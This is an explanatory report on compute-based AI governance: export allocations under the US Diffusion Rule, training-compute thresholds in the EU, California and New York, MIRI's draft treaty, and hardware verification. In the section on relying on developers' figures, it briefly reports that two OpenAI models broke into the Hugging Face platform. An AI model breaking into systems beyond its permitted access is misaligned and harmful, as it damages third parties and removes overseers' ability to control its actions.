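Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a broader approval that limited them by percentage. They could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, so if the rule had covered all of its chips, 7 percent would have been about 350,000 H100e, seven times the country total. The percentage limits would have allowed more chips as a company grew, whereas the country total was fixed.

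### A total derived from cluster size

The company allocations limit total compute, but BIS based them on the size of a single cluster. It estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models and set the allocations about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind that. An approved company could then build AI abroad without catching up with the leaders.

The sites built since then make it possible to check the schedule. If BIS's estimates had been right, each allocation would roughly match the largest cluster of a year earlier:

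| Period | Company allocation in H100s | Largest site a year earlier, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 170,000 | 300,000 |
| End of 2026 | 270,000 | 470,000 |
| End of 2027 | 320,000 | 1,475,000 |

The first figure matches exactly, but BIS underestimated what came next. The allocations grew about threefold a year until the end of 2026, close to the growth rate of the site record, and then almost stopped. BIS may have expected training runs to use only part of a site, which would make its estimates closer than they look. It planned to review only the allocations after 2027, so the gap would have kept growing unless BIS amended the rule.

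BIS also applied the limits to each company separately in each country, without adding up its allocations across borders. In 2027, a company approved in five countries could have owned 1.6 million H100s, more than Colossus 2 holds today. If it had trained a copy of the same model in each country with a low-communication method, and lost efficiency at the rate estimated for DiLoCo, it could have matched a single cluster of about 1.2 million H100s, nearly four times the size BIS meant to allow.

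A country total is harder to get around because it counts every licensed chip, so an ordinary buyer would gain nothing by splitting a cluster across several sites. But it counts chips regardless of their use, so a hospital's chips use up the total as quickly as an AI developer's.

### The country total beside today's sites

Colossus 2 alone now has about 30 times the computing power that ordinary buyers in one country could have imported by the end of 2027. Several sites in the restricted group have also outgrown the limit, or soon will, according to Epoch AI's table from June 2026:

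| Site | Country | H100e | Multiple of the country total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 280,000 in January 2026 | 5.6 |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | 84,000 in April 2026 | 1.7 |
| Start Campus Sines | Portugal | 470,000 planned for September 2027 | 9 |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | 2 million planned for January 2028 | 40 |

Some of these sites would still have been possible under the rule. Oracle, as an American company, could have applied for the broader approval, and so could Microsoft, which uses the site at Sines. G42, the Emirati company that owns the chips at Stargate UAE, would have had to apply for its own allocation, and 2 million H100e is more than six times the limit for 2027. The projects show that a fixed limit can go from generous to tiny within a few years. At the end of 2024, Nusajaya had only 34,000 H100e and would have fitted within Malaysia's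 total.

### Reasons and objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that advanced AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and that exporting large numbers of chips increased the risk that China and other adversaries would obtain them. It noted that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips. It also argued that slowing exports would give governments time to study each generation of models, and developers time to improve safeguards, before the largest clusters spread around the world.

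An industrial motive also helps explain why BIS limited countries' chip totals instead of only the largest clusters. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails" and that the United States not move the technology offshore. A limit on cluster size would have addressed the danger from frontier training but would not have kept most of the world's AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

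Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia opposed the rule from the day it came out. The company argued that the rule would slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness. Nvidia stood to lose sales, but the argument does not depend on that. A country that reached its limit could have turned to a non-American supplier, in which case the rule would have reduced American influence without reducing the country's computing power. This threat was weak in early 2025 because Huawei could make few chips.

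The European Commission also objected to the choice of countries, because only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of allies and the rule restricted the rest. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out another weakness, that every restricted country had the same allocation whatever its size. India, with 1.4 billion people, could import no more than Luxembourg. A uniform limit makes sense for keeping any country from building a frontier cluster, because the number of chips needed for a training run doesn't depend on population. It makes less sense for limiting ordinary use, because larger populations need more chips for that.

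### An unenforced rule and its replacements

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It said the rule would "stymie American innovation" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

A year later, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explained in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remains legally in effect until Commerce formally repeals it. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce disagreed, saying it had only described how it would use its discretion. As late as August 2026, the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile still included an instruction for exporters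 to file a separate application for each country with a TPP limit.

BIS has not issued the replacement. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it in mid-March. In May, BIS reminded exporters that the older requirements still applied, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

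Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that those older controls cover exports of advanced chips to China, Russia and certain countries in the Middle East. They limit the performance of each chip but not a buyer's total computing power, so a buyer can accumulate a large amount from chips below the limit, though it needs more chips and more electricity. BIS also created an approval scheme for foreign data centers in October 2024, before the Diffusion Rule, but the scheme had no fixed allocation for each country.

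When Commerce dropped the Diffusion Rule, it issued new guidance on how buyers use chips. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice for companies on preventing diversion, and a warning about China's own advanced chips. Nextgov reports that Commerce considered it a violation of US export controls to use Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world.

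Exporters now have to look for signs that a customer is acting for a restricted country or training a model for one. This can catch dangerous buyers well below 50,000 H100s while letting harmless ones buy far more. But it depends on sellers and cloud companies knowing their customers, and they can't learn who is renting the machines from a site's size or a country's chip total.

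## Training-compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York impose extra duties on AI developers when the compute used to train a single model exceeds a fixed threshold. The location and ownership of the chips don't matter, so these laws cover training runs split across several sites, which a threshold based on cluster size can miss. But regulators rely on developers to report their training compute, and that figure excludes most experiments and all use of the finished model.

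### Duties under the three laws

The EU's AI Act has two levels of obligations for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The model's provider, usually the company that developed it, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

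California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations and add a revenue test. In California, a "large frontier developer" must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarize for the state the risks of using its own models internally, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Catastrophic risks include an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

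New York originally defined large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state replaced this definition with California's test of more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and cut the penalties by 90 percent. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the changes on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

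| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Took effect January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

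Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a smaller developer above 10²⁶ operations must still publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But the state can seek civil penalties for violations only from large developers.

The thresholds are low for today's hardware. Training with 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million to $28 million at the chip prices Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, and 10²⁶ FLOP costs ten times as much. Colossus 2 could do 10²⁵ FLOP in about three hours at 30 percent of its 8-bit peak.

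### What counts toward the total

Under the Commission's general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data the provider then throws away. If a provider generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

The guidelines exclude compute that helps only by teaching the researchers something, such as exploratory experiments. The following figures are for an imaginary developer:

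| Activity | Compute in 10²⁴ FLOP | Counts in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 | Yes |
| Generating private training data | 3 | Yes |
| Training a second model to score the first one's answers | 0.5 | No |
| Testing the model | 0.5 | No |
| Exploratory experiments | 20 | No |
| Total | 32 | 11 |

The developer used 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but counts only 1.1 × 10²⁵. The generated data puts that count over the threshold. Without it, the count would be 0.8 × 10²⁵.

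California and New York also count compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains for California. Neither state's definition mentions generated data, so a developer near 10²⁶ operations could argue about whether the compute used to generate it counts.

None of the three definitions includes the compute that customers use when they run the finished model. A developer that improves a model's answers by having it reason longer therefore doesn't move closer to any of the thresholds.

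Training a small model on a larger model's output creates another gap. The EU count includes the compute used to generate that output if it isn't public, but not the compute used to train the larger model. A company could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, keep it in-house, and sell a small one trained on its output with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. EU rules might still cover the large model, because the Commission says internal use can count as putting a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service. New York's law covers the large model more clearly, because it applies to models above its threshold whether or not the developer releases them. It also normally requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months.

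### Runs with many sites or owners

The Commission suggests two ways to estimate training compute. One is the usual formula, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their efficiency and the training time. The formula doesn't account for where the chips are. Providers add up the compute from periods with different numbers of chips, and average the peak speeds of different chip types. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

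The two slowly linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would have fallen outside the 2023 US cluster definition. In a hundred days, they could together reach 30 times the EU threshold and three times the California and New York thresholds.

The laws can also apply when separate owners pool their computers to train a model. The pooled run that trained Covenant-72B used almost five times the 10²³ FLOP threshold in the Commission's guidelines, so the model would probably count as a general-purpose model, but not one with systemic risk, if its developer offered it in the EU. New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which might cover the contributors to a pooled run. However, few pools would have enough revenue to trigger the heavier duties.

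A model that passes from one independent developer to another is harder to cover. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

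Suppose nine unrelated developers take turns, each adding 30 percent to the compute already used. A model that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would end at:

10²⁴ × 1.3⁹ ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the Commission compared each modification with the version before it, none of the nine would become the provider, even though the final model would exceed the threshold. The guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case judgment, so the Commission could still hold one of them responsible. Participants built Teutonic-I in a similar way, but within a single organized project.

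New York's law would probably not cover the last developer in such a chain either. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, which seems to exclude a company that only lightly modifies another developer's model.

### Relying on the developer's figure

An EU provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross 10²⁵ FLOP. Because developers plan large runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before pretraining begins. The notification must give the total to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it.

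The provider's estimate needs to be accurate only to within 30 percent. A provider that estimated 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith might actually use 1.2 × 10²⁵ and not realize it had to notify anyone. This margin hardly matters for the largest developers. GPT-4.5, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP or so, would be far above the EU threshold even if that estimate were several times too high.

New York's required reports on new models include details such as release dates, languages and intended uses, but not training compute. The state's new AI office can ask for more information in the disclosure statements that large developers must file every two years. Unless the office asks for training compute and publishes the answers, outsiders will still have to guess which models are above the threshold.

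The EU has stronger powers to check compliance. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and access to models, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining these powers. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions.

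But its capacity is limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

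A similar problem has already arisen with incident reports. After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

Outside audits could help, but California's legislators removed a requirement for yearly audits from SB 53 before passing it. The audits would have started in 2030 and examined whether developers followed their own safety plans. Under a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), licensed organizations would review the safety plans of "very large" frontier developers.

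### How many models will cross the thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many in four steps:

1. They projected that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4-fold from Romeo Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* and 6.3-fold from past growth in training compute, with three times as much weight on Dean's.
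2. They assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
4. They assumed that the largest run would take between 5 and 50 percent of a year's training compute. They then filled each size range with randomly chosen models until its compute ran out, and repeated the whole simulation 1,000 times.

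The table gives the median number of released models above each threshold at the end of the year, with 90 percent ranges:

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP is forecast to grow by more each year, from 32 new models in 2026 to 48 in 2028. If the forecast for 2026 is right, the EU's evaluation unit would have about two models per staff member. Not all 77 models would be subject to the law, however. Some are available only in China, for example, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

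Limited evidence supports the forecast. Its 90 percent ranges contained the true counts for every year from 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning built the model with data from those years. In April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Its later list has 33 models above 10²⁵ and another 22 that might be, which is consistent with the forecast for the end of 2025.

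Leading companies now disclose too little about training compute for anyone to test the forecast for 2026 with public data. GPT-6 Astra would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP under both of the earlier assumptions about its chips, but would exceed 10²⁷ FLOP under only one.

The forecast also assumes that 40 percent of compute spending goes to the final training runs of released models, which looks doubtful because the share at OpenAI in 2024 was only 7 percent. A constant error in this share might not matter much, since the simulation reproduces past counts. But if companies keep shifting compute toward experiments and inference faster than Kumar and Manning assumed, fewer models will cross the thresholds than they forecast. Their data also leave out many lesser-known models, which biases the median downward.

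### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. For example, a regulator could apply rules for the next three months to any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest existing one. Kumar and Manning expect the median number of new models covered each year to stay between 14 and 16 from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range of 7 to 35 in 2028.

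Setting the threshold at one tenth of the largest training run would make the regulator's workload more predictable, but the regulator would have to know the size of that run. If the largest run is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-6 Astra used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A new model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be covered in the first case and exempt in the second, so a company deciding whether it had to comply would need to know how much compute a competitor had used, which is secret.

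A relative threshold can also exempt models that are still dangerous. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a new model as large as today's leader would fall below a one-tenth threshold after:

log(10) ÷ log(5) ≈ 1.4 years

A model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after a rival trains a larger one, but a relative threshold could miss it. Better methods would make this problem worse, since a later model could reach the same ability with less compute. A relative threshold makes more sense for finding unfamiliar risks, which are likely to appear first in the most capable models.

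The EU law sets a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it defines systemic-risk models by whether their capabilities match those of the most advanced models, a standard the Commission expects to rise over time. The provider of a model slightly above the threshold can therefore argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced. But the provider bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

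### Compute as a first filter

According to Kumar and Manning's summary, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter to find models that deserve closer examination. Training compute is correlated with capability, and a developer can calculate it before the model exists and more easily than most other measures. On this view, a threshold doesn't have to identify dangerous models accurately if the duties it triggers are mainly to test the model and report the results.

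The computer scientist Sara Hooker doubts that compute predicts risk well enough to decide which models need a closer look. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency among models, which supports her view. An efficient model trained with about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP might perform as well as an inefficient one trained with 10²⁵, but a threshold of 10²⁵ would not flag it.

The reply to Hooker is stronger in the EU than in the American states. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, but someone must first identify the model. New York defines a frontier model by compute alone. From 2028, the state's AI office must publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to the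 law.

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold begins to cover start-ups that can't easily bear the cost of regulation. Raising the threshold protects them, but developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute, so a higher threshold misses models as capable as those once covered. Ball noted that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion parameters matched the original on key benchmarks.

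If chips keep becoming 30 percent more cost-effective each year, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that now costs $140 million to $280 million will cost $38 million to $75 million in five years. To allow for such declines, SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below that cost within about one to four years, after which the cost test would determine which models the law covered.

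SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act protect small companies through the revenue test instead. This addresses Ball's concern about start-ups without raising the compute threshold, but it does nothing about capable models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Ball accepts that thresholds can work for a few years to get the largest companies to talk to the government, but he thinks anything more lasting needs a different basis.

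### Rules based on a company's total spending

Proposals for entity-based regulation would apply rules to a company once its total research and development spending passed a set amount. This aggregate measure includes experiments and unreleased models as well as final training runs. The revenue test in California and New York also covers the whole company, but it measures sales, and a well-funded laboratory can do dangerous research before it sells anything.

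The table applies each test to five imaginary developers. The $1 billion trigger for R&D spending is also only an illustration:

| Developer | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | R&D over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with one run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $150 million of R&D | Yes | No | No | No |
| Laboratory with a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $1.5 billion of R&D and no sales | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
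| Large company with runs up to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $5 billion of R&D | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large company with runs up to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and $2 billion of R&D | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Volunteer pool with a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No | No | No |

The laboratory without sales would have only the lighter duties in New York, even though its model used three times the threshold compute. Under an R&D trigger, it would have the same duties as its larger competitors. The trigger would also cover the company with runs of up to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the American thresholds do not cover.

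If GPT-5 used less than about 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as seems likely, a similar model released today would not be a "frontier model" in California. OpenAI would still have duties for its larger models, but not for that one. The company spent about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, so an entity-based rule with almost any reasonable trigger would have covered it throughout.

A spending trigger could miss the start-up and the volunteer pool, since either could produce a systemic-risk model under EU law for far less than $1 billion. Better methods will make such cases more common. A spending trigger may also cover a company that spends a large research budget on harmless specialist systems, although regulators could then ask the company for little more than a description of its work.

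Regulators would still depend on companies' own figures and would need rules for how companies calculate them. For example, Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 is $5 billion or $7 billion, depending on an accounting assumption. Both are well above a $1 billion trigger, but a similar difference could determine whether a company near the threshold is covered. Legislators would also have to specify whether running AI agents that do research counts as R&D or inference.

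## Proposed international limits on chips, clusters and training runs

The EU, California and New York rely on developers to report how much compute they used. Rival governments are unlikely to trust reports from each other's companies, so proposals for an international agreement combine a limit on training runs with checks on clusters and chips. If an agreement bans smaller runs, inspectors have to find smaller clusters. The strictest proposal would require owners to register even a single modern server.

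### A ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body would coordinate inspections.

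The draft treaty would treat training runs differently according to their size:

| Training compute | Rule | Existing models of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, monitoring, and only approved methods | INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned | |

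The ban would start at a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's systemic-risk duties. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models were already above that threshold in mid-2025. Many of these models' developers have published the weights, so under the treaty, people could keep using the models but not train them much further.

Developers would count the operations they performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever was higher. This rule would settle how to count operations at different numerical precisions, which the 2023 US executive order left open.

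Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and because better methods will let the same amount of compute produce a more capable model by the time a treaty takes effect.

### Why the cluster line is so low

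Owners would have to register every cluster of more than 16 H100e and keep it in a facility open to inspection. The same rules would apply to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the total for 16 H100s. The 2023 order's cluster threshold was thousands of times higher than 16 H100e.

The order covered only chips that were in one data center and had fast links. Under the MIRI draft, chips form a cluster if they are in one place, are in machines linked at more than 25 Gbit/s, or work together on a job. Linked campuses would therefore count as one cluster, as would machines training a model together over the internet.

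The line is so low because even a small cluster can complete a large run if it has enough time. Scher and colleagues calculate how long 16 H100s would need, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50 percent of peak speed:

speed = 16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

time to 10²² FLOP = 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

time to 10²⁴ FLOP = 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

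The owner of an unregistered cluster could thus reach the monitoring threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the ban. At 30 percent of peak, the times would be 12 days and 3.3 years. The same calculation for larger clusters shows why a higher line would not work:

| Cluster size, H100e | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
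| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1.475 million (Colossus 2) | 7 seconds | 11 minutes |

If the treaty exempted clusters of up to 1,000 H100e, inspectors would have less than two weeks to discover a banned run before it finished.

A lower threshold would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100e, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to locate. They acknowledge that even a threshold of 16 H100e would be challenging to enforce, but that the technical body might have to lower it to 8.

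Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. To provide the same protection, the cluster threshold would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100e to about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6, less than a single H100, after three.

For this reason, the treaty would also ban research into better ways of building general AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could monitor it through interviews and whistleblowers. Without the ban, the same limits on runs and clusters would soon give much less protection.

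### A second cap, on operations per second

Unlike the US AI Diffusion Rule, which set limits on total chip imports, the MIRI draft doesn't limit how many chips a country may have. Owners could run existing models on as many registered chips as they liked.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would limit the use of models as well as their training. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2023) called for hard national and international limits. His essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes capping both the total computation that goes into a neural network and its rate of computation.

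The rate limit would cover a danger that a training cap misses, which is that a model below the cap can still do a great deal of work if its owner runs many copies at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy needs 10¹³ FLOP/s, as in the earlier example of a model that produces 50 tokens a second. A limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would allow 100,000 copies, and a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would allow 10 million.

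These figures assume that all the copies count as one system. If copies were counted separately, each would be far below either limit, and the owner could run as many as the available chips allowed. The rule would need to define when copies that share a task or an owner form a single system. The rule also wouldn't stop a model from reasoning for longer at the same speed.

Scher and colleagues chose not to limit inference because they wanted to stop training before anyone had built a dangerous model. They accept that a treaty would have to control inference too if a model could already do much of the work of AI research. METR's findings about AI's part in the speedup at Anthropic make that condition look closer now than it did when they wrote in 2025. This strengthens the case for a limit like Aguirre's second one.

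Aguirre also counts training compute more broadly than the EU does. In *Keep the Future Human*, a model's total includes the compute used for data preparation, training and fine-tuning. If another AI system produced some of the data, the total also includes the compute behind that system, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the data.

Aguirre's count would close the gap in the EU rules for small models trained on a larger model's output, because it adds the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's. If the larger model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the smaller one 5 × 10²⁴, the smaller one's total would be about 1.05 × 10²⁶. This total better reflects where the smaller model's abilities came from, but calculating it requires records that developers may not have. Text from the web, for example, can include the output of models whose training compute is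 secret.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill, not yet law, that combines a compute threshold with tests of what a system can do. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI, defined in its section-by-section summary as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

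The permanent ban on superintelligence would cover, regardless of compute, systems that outperform people in most areas and systems capable of wiping out humanity or stripping it of power. A further ban would apply to systems with any of six "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive people and the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

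These tests could catch a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, but only after it was trained and examined. The compute threshold can apply before training starts, so using both makes sense, provided the list of traits separates dangerous systems from ordinary ones.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill's list of traits covers current AI. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors said when they introduced the bill that current models can automate research. On that reading, the bill would outlaw models already in use, whatever their training compute.

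The bill would bind only people and companies under US law. Sanders and Casar say in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

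### Checking sites, chips and runs

Inspectors would need different evidence for each part of a combined agreement. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 methods and rated how close each was to use. "Near-term" methods need engineering work but no fundamental research:

| Target | Method | Readiness | Cost or burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites | Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Sites already meter their power |
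| Large sites | Physical inspection | Usable now | Takes a lot of labor and isn't continuous |
| Stock of chips | Registry | Near-term | Tracking each chip from factory to destruction |
| Stock of chips | Location checks by software | Near-term | Under $1 million over several years |
| Training runs | Cloud companies' records | Usable now | Companies already collect the data |
| Training runs | Meters built into chips | Needs research and development | Under 1% of chip area in one design, and 5.5 to 8 years to develop and deploy |

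Satellites can find large sites by photographing their cooling equipment or detecting their heat in infrared images. Power data can then give a rough estimate of how much computing a site does. But the method can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, without further evidence. Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms.

Power data is also of little use for small clusters. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or roughly 1/8,000 of the power of Colossus 2. A 16-chip cluster would use much less, so enforcing MIRI's 16-chip threshold would depend on chip records.

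Each country would have 120 days to give the treaty's technical body a register of its clusters, listing the location, type, number and connections of their chips, with serial numbers where available. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Fewer than two dozen plants could make the more advanced kinds of chips in 2023, so tracking them is easier than tracking a product with thousands of manufacturers.

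Location checks could show whether registered chips were where their owners said they were. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Several dozen servers around the world could narrow down its location. By one estimate, such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain. It would show where a chip is, but not what it is computing.

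Inspectors would rely heavily on information from the developer to check the size of a run. The MIRI draft would require anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Cloud companies' billing records could help check the estimate, but each company has records only for its own customers, and developers with their own chips may have none.

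Software can also recognize AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites tests in which it was 95 percent accurate across ten types of model, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to hide what they were doing.

Meters inside the chips would provide more direct evidence of a run's size. H100s already count their operations, but their counters are designed for finding faults and are not secure enough for a treaty. Ansari cites estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure meters, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips had them. Until then, Scher and colleagues see no workable alternative to gathering chips in places inspectors can visit, short of destroying them.

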